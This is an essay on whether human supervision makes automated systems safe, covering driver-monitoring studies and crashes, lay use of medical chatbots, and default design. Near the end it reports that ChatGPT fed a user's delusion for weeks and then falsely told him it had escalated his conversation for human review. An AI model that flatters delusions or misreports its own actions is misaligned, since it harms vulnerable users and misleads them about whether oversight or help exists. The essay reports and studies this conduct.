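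The study had a small sample of 14 drivers, 12 of them men. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall from nine lockouts in the first week to one in the last mostly reflects that driver's behavior. Two people tried to turn Autopilot back on two seconds after a lockout. The study didn't measure crashes, and several short lapses may be less dangerous than one long one. The rise in first-stage reminders is better supported than the fall in lockouts because it is based on thousands of events.

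In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist. The drivers had about 90 minutes of training, and the researchers divided them into three groups because Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project. Drivers in every group were more likely to eat, groom themselves or handle a device with Pilot Assist on than when they drove without help. Among the 20 drivers who took part before the second update, distraction with Pilot Assist increased in the second half of their month in the study.

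The nine drivers who started after that update were highly distracted from the beginning. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. That figure covers only these nine of the 29 drivers, and they were unusual regardless of automation. They held a phone for 9% of their highway driving in any mode, compared with less than 2% in each of the other groups.

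The earlier drivers were also taught mainly how to use the system within its limits, while the last nine heard more about its benefits. The software and recruitment rules had changed as well, so we can't tell from the study whether training explains the difference. Drivers also chose when to use Pilot Assist. Someone who wants to unwrap a sandwich may switch it on first, so some of the distraction might have happened without it.

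Despite these findings, Mueller and colleagues argue that robust safeguards could teach safer habits, because the drivers they studied learned the system's constraints quickly. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned that if a car trains people to think that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "that's exactly what they'll do."

Both seem right. The alerts taught drivers to satisfy a torque sensor. If the car measured attention properly, the same ability to learn might improve safety, and camera-based alerts should teach drivers better.

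### Two crashes in front of a camera

Ford's BlueCruise uses such a camera, mounted on the steering column, to track the driver's gaze. On certain mapped highways, the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using this hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles just over a week apart, and three people died. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes in unusual detail.

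Ford's software treated a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. It then showed a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still didn't look up, the alerts became more urgent and the car eventually braked to about 6 miles per hour or to a stop. But a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds could restart the five-second timer.

On 24 February 2024, a man was driving through San Antonio, Texas, following directions to a charging station. His car hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of the highway, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at almost 75 miles per hour. Its camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

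| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He spent one second out of five looking at the road. No single look at the screen came close to the five-second limit, so he received no alert during this period, and the software classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. In the 30 seconds before the crash, he looked away for between 14 and 20 seconds and received two alerts, the second eight seconds before impact. According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may well have believed it, because a person who keeps glancing up can feel attentive without ever looking long enough to recognise a stopped car.

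The crash in Philadelphia on 3 March involved a different weakness. A 23-year-old woman who had been drinking drove through a 45 mph work zone at 72 mph and hit two stopped vehicles, killing both of their drivers. The camera data showed her looking towards the windscreen for the final five seconds, but a picture from two seconds before the impact showed her holding a rectangular object, apparently at the top of the steering wheel.

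Investigators put another driver in the same model of car and had him hold a phone in that position. When he looked at the phone, the software consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The NTSB concluded that the original driver could have used her phone without setting off an alert.

The investigators also criticised how Ford had combined BlueCruise with the car's other safety features. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise was running. Neither driver had done so, but the braking system still didn't respond to the stopped vehicles. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed in the dark, which left the driver as the last protection.

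Adaptive cruise control didn't help either, because Ford had designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles per hour. Otherwise, it might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake suddenly in traffic. This is a reasonable engineering compromise, but the owner's manual didn't specifically mention it, so even a driver who had read the whole manual wouldn't have known.

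BlueCruise could also work with an optional feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. Drivers could set it to allow up to 20 miles per hour over the limit. The Philadelphia driver was going faster than that, so the feature must have been off. At its most permissive setting, it would still have let her car drive through the work zone at 65 miles per hour.

Ford had avoided some of the mistakes in older designs by using a camera as well as a torque sensor and restricting hands-free driving to suitable highways. Both IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, which makes the crashes more worrying for the industry.

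Stricter monitoring is possible. To earn a top safety rating from Euro NCAP, Europe's car-testing programme, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds. It must also add up shorter glances away from the road and respond when they total ten seconds in any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets that count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the ten-second limit. Another warning may not have saved anyone, though, because he had received one eight seconds before the crash and gone back to looking at the screen.

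The NTSB asked Ford to make its cameras detect repeated glances and phones in the driver's line of sight. It also asked for tighter speed settings and for emergency braking to stay on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It argued that makers should design systems that keep drivers involved, because telling people to pay attention has limited effect. One approach is to let the driver and the car share the steering. The car then follows its lane a little less precisely, and drivers can feel this, so they are less inclined to leave everything to the car. This works only when the driver's hands are on the wheel, so it doesn't suit a product whose main attraction is hands-free driving.

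Better instruction would probably not have prevented these crashes. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash, or in its earlier investigations of partial automation. It reasoned that drivers keep learning after they have read the manual. Each uneventful mile on a straight road gives them another reason to think the car can handle the road. Bainbridge described the same relaxation effect in process plants. An experienced driver may therefore be harder to protect than a nervous beginner.

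### "Fully attentive" drivers

Manufacturers reply, correctly, that they tell drivers to stay attentive. Ford tells drivers in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." Tesla says its systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

The reply deserves some weight. A driver who gets drunk, picks up a phone and speeds through a work zone has made several bad choices that weren't Ford's. The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both BlueCruise crashes and treated shortcomings in the technology as contributing factors.

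A crash in a car with automation isn't always the automation's fault. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that ran into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

But an instruction to stay attentive is a warning, the weakest remedy in the order of controls. A safety case could rely on it only if drivers generally followed it, and the month-long studies give little evidence that they do. Carmakers have had years to learn this. In an earlier fatal crash near Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

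The question has become more pressing as the systems do more of the driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving can obey traffic signals and change lanes, but despite its name, it still requires the driver's supervision. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with this system after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and several crashes. In March 2026, it stepped up a separate investigation of 3.2 million vehicles over concerns that the system may fail to detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor.

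Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. A congressman cited the videos in September when he asked whether the government had tested Tesla's safeguards against sunglasses, hats and covered cameras. The videos can't show how common sleeping is, and some people will pretend to be asleep for attention online. Still, if even a few of the videos are genuine, a driver can fall asleep without the car stopping promptly.

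In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three deadly crashes from federal records to the public list. The government had redacted parts of those records. A report that a system was engaged also doesn't establish that it caused the crash.

A federal jury in Miami has also considered the manufacturers' reply, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. His Model S went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to the Chinese technology outlet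 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and the case went to a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the compensation is taken as $43 million, the limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million. The three states argue that very large awards discourage useful innovation. The final amount is uncertain, and Tesla could still win outright.

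Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. One concerned a Model S that hit a fire engine on a California highway in February 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. Before the settlement, the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraudulent misrepresentation claim to proceed, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential, so the settlement does not show which side was right.

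The Miami jury divided responsibility between McGee and Tesla, which seems a sensible way to think about partial automation, whatever happens to the damages award. McGee shouldn't have reached for his phone, and Tesla could have predicted that some driver would.

### Cars without a supervising driver

A more radical solution is to stop relying on the driver. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its passengers may read, sleep or look at their phones. In the formula for harm, this sets the user catch rate at zero. The company has to make the rest of the system safe enough without the passenger's help, and it can't blame a crash on the passenger for not watching.

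Waymo has so far found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is even roughly right, removing the human supervisor doesn't have to make driving more dangerous.

The comparison is limited because Waymo analysed the crashes itself and compared its cars with ordinary drivers, not with people using Autopilot or BlueCruise. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, so the result doesn't show how the same technology would perform on every road in the country. The injury result is weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer (a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads) and take far more driving to compare with any confidence.

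Waymo's cars also make mistakes that a human driver would probably not make. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

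An attentive driver would probably have turned away from the roadworks, so removing the driver has a disadvantage. It also changes how a company can respond to a mistake. Waymo could take its whole fleet off the freeways without persuading passengers to be more careful. Tesla and Ford can improve their software too, but as long as their safety case includes a supervising driver, they also have to change the habits of millions of people who have learned that they can usually look away.

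## What the public does with chatbot answers

Waymo could take the supervising driver out of its cars because the cars carry their own sensors, but a chatbot company can't do the same with its users. When somebody asks about a headache, only that person knows how suddenly it began and whether their neck is stiff, and only they can decide to go to hospital.

A chatbot user can therefore do more damage than the formula for harm allows. The formula's worst case is a user who catches no errors, but a user can also cause an error by leaving out a symptom, or reject a correct answer.

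An exchange with a chatbot can go wrong when the user describes the problem, when the model answers, when the user interprets the answer, or when the user acts on it.

### The Oxford trial

The fullest evidence comes from a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as being a 20-year-old student who gets a severe headache. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

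The participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions that influenced their choice. The five options were looking after themselves at home, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

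The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models, with no person in between:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

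The models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, naming one in a little under half of cases (1.76 times the odds). The groups didn't differ significantly in the level of care they chose. Across the whole trial, people chose the right level of care 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

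Choosing the right level of care matters more for safety than naming the condition, because a patient who calls an ambulance without knowing the name of their illness will still get help. The models alone chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases, so a participant who copied the model would often have been wrong too. When people used the models, accuracy was at least 60 percentage points lower than the models' own for naming conditions, but about 12 points lower for choosing care.

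The scoring may explain part of the 60-point gap. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of a match, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The scoring can't explain why the control group did better than the people with chatbots, though, because the researchers scored both groups the same way.

### What the user tells the model

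To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read a random sample of 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, but the other nine never did.

One participant with a gallstones scenario asked Command R+ about the pain without saying where it was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would ask about all three. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to say.

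More attention wouldn't necessarily have helped these people. The text in front of them contained the facts, but it also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, and they didn't know which ones mattered. Models do badly when details are missing. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes a study in which several well-known chatbots got cases wrong 80% of the time with limited information, but performed well with more complete information.

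A chatbot can ask for the missing details, as a doctor does. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States who described their own symptoms. The Google researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four interviewed the user, two covering the standard questions that doctors learn in training and two letting the model choose its own.

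The researchers then compared the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses with the diagnosis that 1,228 users reported getting from a health professional. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. The standard questions and the model's own questions worked about equally well. Overall, the reported diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five about 78% of the time. Clinicians who read a sample of the same conversations produced less accurate lists, although they might have done better if they could have asked their own questions.

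Having the chatbot interview the user removes a hazard by design, because it helps people who don't know what a doctor would want to know, but it depends on their patience. Only about a third of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled in the Fitbit study completed a conversation, so the results provide little evidence about users who give up early. According to Breda and colleagues, all the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation.

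### What the model answers

A model can give a bad answer even when it has the right information. In the Oxford transcripts, one model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. Two others focused on a single term in the user's message ("Saudi Arabia" in one case) that had little to do with the problem.

In the worst example, the student with the headache had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Two participants sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

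Only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. That is an important clue, so the two messages weren't quite equivalent. But the doctors' list for this scenario also included meningitis, which can cause all three symptoms that both people reported, so the advice to lie down in a dark room was dangerous even without that detail.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make serious mistakes, which a few transcripts can't show. Its benchmark, a standard set of test cases, is built from questions that family doctors and other generalists send to specialists. It has 100 cases in ten specialties, such as cardiology and dermatology. For each case, the researchers compiled a long list of things a doctor might do, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A model's answer counts as a potentially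 severe error if it recommends something all three physicians rated 1 or leaves out something all three rated 9.

The latest version of the benchmark covers 20 notable LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools made the fewest. For comparison, the researchers scored an imaginary adviser who recommends doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

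The pharmacist example assumed one dangerous error in every 1,000 answers. Even the lowest error rate here is 29 times higher, but the comparison is unfair to the models. These cases had already puzzled a doctor, and most questions to a chatbot are far easier. The automatic grader was also strict, and often marked a recommendation as missing when the model had only implied it.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Members of the public can look up a dose they are given, but an incomplete answer doesn't look wrong, and they would need medical knowledge to notice what is missing. It seems safest to assume that untrained users will miss almost all omissions.

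Wu and colleagues also had physicians identify changes to each case that shouldn't affect the recommendations, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases, though the clinical tools declined less than the general-purpose LLMs. Newer models therefore still have some of the inconsistency that the two headache patients encountered.

### What the user takes from the answer

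A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the Oxford conversations, but users named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. About half or more of the users who had seen a correct condition left it out. This drop was larger than the earlier one from about 95% to 69%, which came from users' incomplete messages and poor chatbot answers combined.

The users had a difficult choice, even if they seem careless. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the conversation.

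*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), an announcement from Bangor University, where one of the trial's doctors works, describes a two-way communication breakdown. Users often didn't know what to tell the model, and its replies frequently mixed good and poor recommendations.

Some people judged the answer by how it sounded. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another was more careful and seems to have held back some symptoms to test whether the model's suggestions fitted them. A third, given a kidney stone scenario, noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Untrained users can catch errors, but a safety case can't assume that all of them will.

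The people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done no better at choosing care and worse at naming conditions. A company that relied on customer satisfaction would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot had helped them.

Doctors also fail to use good advice from chatbots. Wu and colleagues ran a trial in which 101 American physicians wrote plans for cases from the benchmark, with and without AI. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those using conventional resources, but they scored below leading models working alone and often left out appropriate recommendations that had appeared in their own chats. If they had added all of the model's suggestions to their plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model alone. When they used the model,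 they exchanged fewer than two messages on average.

Medical training evidently doesn't solve this problem. But a doctor may leave out a suggestion because it seems too obvious to write down, and the grader would count that as an omission.

### How often people check

A user who is unsure of an answer can check it elsewhere, and many chatbots now link to their sources. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured what people do with these options. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Half of the answers were wrong. One question asked which man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the wrong answer was a species of mosquito.

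Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The researchers counted ordinary websites separately from AI tools and AI-written search summaries:

| Visited an ordinary website | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For all six questions | 82 | 41% |
| For one to five questions | 54 | 27% |
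| For none | 63 | 32% |

Most people had a fixed habit of either checking the chatbot's answers or not, and they were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This is probably the most troubling result for a safety case, because the share of errors that users catch depends on people checking the answers that need it. People visited ordinary websites more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but they were poor judges of which questions were hard.

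People who opened more websites to check the chatbot's answers were not noticeably more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree, and they suspect many participants stopped as soon as they found one page that supported the chatbot. People who tended to consult other AI tools did get more answers right, though the experiment can't show whether the tools helped or those people were better at searching.

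Links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. Participants could easily use the search button instead, so the figure may be higher for a chatbot used on its own. Still, a company that presents source links as a safeguard should show that users open them, which it could measure from its logs.

Several features of the experiment encouraged people to check. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer, had a search button in front of them and knew that software was recording their website visits. The researchers also excluded 32 of the original 231 people, for reasons such as failing attention checks or rushing through while agreeing with every answer. Such exclusions are normal in psychology, but they remove some of the inattentive users who matter most to a safety case. If none of the 32 had opened an ordinary website, the share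 who never did would rise from 32% to 41%.

These were trivia questions, though, and people may take more care over their health. An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues discuss, gives some reason to doubt that. People who answered medical questions with an AI tool checked other sources less than people without one, and they did worse.

Making everyone more suspicious of chatbots could easily do more harm than good. In the experiment, people who trusted chatbots less did better when the chatbot was wrong but worse when it was right, because they rejected good answers. The two effects roughly cancelled out with half of the answers wrong, but real chatbots are right far more often than that about most things. Familiarity with AI terms such as "hallucination" was more useful. People who knew these terms didn't check more often, but they were better at finding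 the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

### What people do next

A wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of whether people act on a chatbot's advice, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers told everyone to treat the advice with caution.

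About 75% of people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. For conversations about health, the figure was 73%. People were somewhat less likely to follow advice on the most serious problems, but 62% still did. They followed advice with larger or less reversible consequences about as often as trivial advice.

These figures are self-reported, and some people may have exaggerated. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so part of the 75% may reflect a general tendency to say yes when asked about taking a suggestion. Even so, most users seem willing to act on what a chatbot tells them.

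This is surprising given the Oxford trial, where people often left out what the chatbot had said. People may be willing to follow a clear suggestion but bad at choosing among several. If so, a chatbot that gives one definite recommendation will have more influence, for good or ill, than one that lists possibilities. Neither trial tested this explanation directly.

The advice was mostly harmless. The researchers used a second model to screen each message before the participant saw it, and later judged that 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. Without the screening, 22 people, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one of these messages. At that rate, about 96,000 people would see one if ten million had a similar conversation without screening. Because the screening worked, the trial can't show how many of them would have followed the harmful advice. It also covers only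 one short conversation with each participant, and the most alarming reports about chatbots involve much longer ones.

At the follow-up, well-being was no higher among people who had received the advice than among those who had chatted about hobbies.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they tested are now old. They acknowledge that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. Their results give reason for caution, because the three models mostly passed exam questions about the same conditions, yet in several cases fewer than 20% of users got the scenario right even though the model scored above 80%. Tests in which another LLM played the patient were also poor predictors of what real people did.

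The participants were also role-playing, for a payment of £2.25. They felt no pain or fear, and had less reason to persist than someone who was really ill. But they worked from a description by doctors that contained everything relevant, whereas a real patient may never notice an important symptom. It's hard to say whether these differences made the participants do better or worse than real patients would.

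OpenAI has raised similar objections. According to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI replied that the Oxford team used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since dealt with some of the concerns. The same article covers a newer study from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, in which ChatGPT recognised textbook emergencies but often misjudged how long a patient could wait in more complicated cases. OpenAI said that this study didn't reflect how people really use the product. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives this objection some support, arguing that the form of a test affects how often a chatbot seems to choose the wrong level of care. That work had no human participants, so it doesn't cover how people interpret the model's answers.

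Evidence from newer models suggests that the gap has narrowed in one respect. The Fitbit study shows that a chatbot can get enough information from ordinary people to make a good diagnosis if it interviews them. But the study ended with the chatbot's list of diagnoses and didn't measure what people understood or did. Researchers who looked at what people take from an answer still found the old problem. Physicians left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, and a third of the people using GPT-4.1 never opened an ordinary website to check its answers.

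*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial led by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's listing, the researchers randomly assigned people to use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine to work out what was wrong and what care to seek. Each person first guessed without help. Unlike the Oxford trial, this design can separate whether a chatbot improves on someone's own judgement from whether it improves on a search.

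### Compared with a search, or with nothing

Many people have benefited from a chatbot's medical advice. Bean and colleagues cite a newspaper report that ChatGPT suggested the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to explain it. Michigan Public quotes Robert Wachter, a doctor who encourages patients to use chatbots, and mentions cases in which the advice saved lives. These stories show that chatbots can help, but not how often they do, because useless answers are less likely to make the news.

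The benefit of a chatbot depends on what people would do otherwise. In the Oxford trial the alternative was a search engine and the National Health Service's website, which is free and written for patients. People without such a good alternative might gain more. Older online symptom checkers, which work through a fixed set of questions, are a weak alternative. A 2015 review of 23 of them, which Breda and colleagues cite, found that they put the correct diagnosis first only 34% of the time.

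For general searches, the main advantage of chatbots seems to be convenience. In two studies from 2025 that Yazan and colleagues summarise, people using a chatbot performed about as well as people using a search engine, with less effort. In one of the studies, the chatbot users also felt more successful, although they weren't.

Newer models seem to give better financial advice than many people expected. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes research by Taha Choukhmane of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues. They asked 1,000 adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, and gave these requests to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers throughout their lives. The models generally encouraged people to save more, spread their investments and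 take less risk as they grew older. Their most obvious mistake was telling people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings.

The simulated people followed the models' advice exactly, but real users may not. The models gave better advice when requests included full financial details and clear assumptions, as an economist would write them. People who had never used AI for financial advice wrote requests that led the models to recommend saving less. Following that advice would leave them with almost $100,000 less by age 60 than people who had used AI for financial advice before.

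## Default behaviour and default settings

People who had never asked an AI about money got worse advice because their requests left out important details. A company could try to teach them to write better requests, but few of them are trying to learn. It could instead change the system's defaults, which are what the system does when the user chooses nothing. A safe default protects people who never open a menu or read a notice.

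A familiar example of a default is a setting, such as whether a conversation is private. A model's behaviour is also a default, since hardly anyone tells a chatbot in advance how to handle an emergency.

### Why people keep what they are given

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep default settings. Changing a setting takes effort, because the user has to find it, understand it and decide. People also treat the default as implied advice, assuming that whoever chose it had a reason. Finally, the default becomes a reference point because people compare every alternative with what they already have, and giving something up tends to feel worse than never having had it.

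Inattention also keeps people on default settings. Economists led by Hunt Allcott ran an experiment with people who used Google on their computers. When the researchers required them to choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point, so most preferred Google. But when the researchers changed the default to Bing, many never changed it back.

In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults, with about 74,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size would, for example, raise the share of people choosing an option from half to roughly three-quarters when it becomes the default. The results varied a lot, and in two studies people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults worked better when people read them as advice or as something they already had. A careless default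 is therefore dangerous, because users may take it for a recommendation.

These averages may be too high. Journals prefer striking results, so studies that find no effect often stay unpublished, which is called publication bias. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented, and found an average effect of 0.43. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a correction for publication bias and got 0.04, which would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 52%. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, they estimated an effect of 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, and judged the evidence inconclusive.

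The correction seriously weakens the case for nudging in general, but it matters less for safety defaults. The average combines very different interventions, from reminder letters to canteen layouts, and some defaults have had large effects in the field. When an American company began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically, participation rose from 49% to 86%. The studies also mostly measure what people do when they face a decision. Most chatbot users will never face a decision about safeguards, so they get the default whatever the true size of the effect. For users who do face that decision, the company can count how many switch the default off.

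### What the model does without being asked

When a model asks for missing facts, the user doesn't have to know which ones matter. Asking made the chatbot in the Fitbit study more accurate, but users will soon stop answering if a chatbot asks several questions before explaining how to boil an egg. A sensible rule is to ask only when the answer could change the advice. For example, whether to rest or go to hospital can depend on whether a headache began suddenly, as in the Oxford trial.

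A model can also bring up an emergency that the user hasn't recognised or doesn't want to name. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company has trained ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the UK, so they don't have to look for a number. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

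Such messages are rare, which makes them hard to detect without many false alarms. By the same estimate, about one message in 10,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would find 99 of the 100 real cases but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The default response therefore has to do little harm when a healthy person receives it by mistake. It could be a kind sentence and a phone number, but not a locked account or a call to the police.

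When a model declines to reinforce a delusion, users don't have to doubt a belief that feels certain, which they may be unable to do. OpenAI's August 2025 post gives the example of someone who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have treated this as play and encouraged it. OpenAI said it was working on an update that would make the model explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and suggest rest.

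### The Allan Brooks conversation

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation took 300 hours over about three weeks (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). He stopped believing this with help from Google's Gemini, a rival chatbot.

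Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety, then went through the transcripts, more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) starts with the end of the exchange, when Brooks had realised what was happening and told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks, sceptical, asked whether this was true, ChatGPT answered that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it wrote that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

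ChatGPT had made all of this up. It couldn't start a human review or see whether any automatic flag existed, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler.

Brooks doubted the answer, questioned it and followed it up, as a careful user should, but he was asking the same system that had misled him. Even Adler, who knew how OpenAI's systems worked, found the replies so convincing that he wrote to the company to ask whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. A safety case shouldn't rely on the public to tell whether such replies are true when a former safety researcher couldn't. A false promise of help may also be worse than no promise, because a person who thinks help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere.

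Adler proposes giving the model an up-to-date list of its own functions and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. This would protect users without requiring them to do anything.

Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" of the experience, and the first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. When he objected that he was reporting psychological harm, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He tried a third time, with files full of excerpts, and got no further.

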